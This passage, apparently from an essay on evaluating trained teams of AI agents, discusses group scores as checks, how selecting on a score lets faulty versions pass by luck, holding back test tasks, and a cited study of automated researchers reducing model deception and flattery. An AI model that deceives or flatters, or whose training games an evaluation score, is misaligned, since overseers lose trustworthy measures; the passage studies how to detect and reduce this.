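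Group scores would then show what training on single acts misses. They include the victim's contribution, which Kjaer's counts of pecks left out, and they would show if a team of polite, honest agents never finished its tasks. The developer should compare the trained team with one that has had the same amount of unrelated training, for the same reason that breeders need a neutral control.

The group score works as a check only while nobody selects on it. If a team fails and the developer adjusts the training until one passes, the developer is selecting on the score. If each faulty version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a developer who tries ten of them has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one pass. Developers should therefore hold back some group tasks, preferably with unfamiliar partners and affected outsiders, and use them once at the end.

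Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, did something similar with single models. They had AI agents propose and test training methods, then keep improving the ones that did best on safety tests. Selection was used to choose the training methods, which then changed the model's behaviour directly. For each of ten problems, including deception and flattery, the best methods also reduced the problem on a test the search had not used, in longer audits, and in larger models. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Existing tests already measure all ten problems well, which is not yet true of cooperation among agents.

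The opposite order may suit tasks where nobody can describe good teamwork at the start. Wang and colleagues used group results to evolve what their agents found rewarding, and the agents then learned from those rewards. With language models, a developer could evolve a constitution by group score, have people review it, and train agents only on the rules the reviewers approve. A reviewer of the rules from Kumar and colleagues' experiment could keep the instruction to deposit resources immediately and add one requiring agents to report what they are doing. The developer would then have to score the teams again, because a rule that helped in one set may not help in another.
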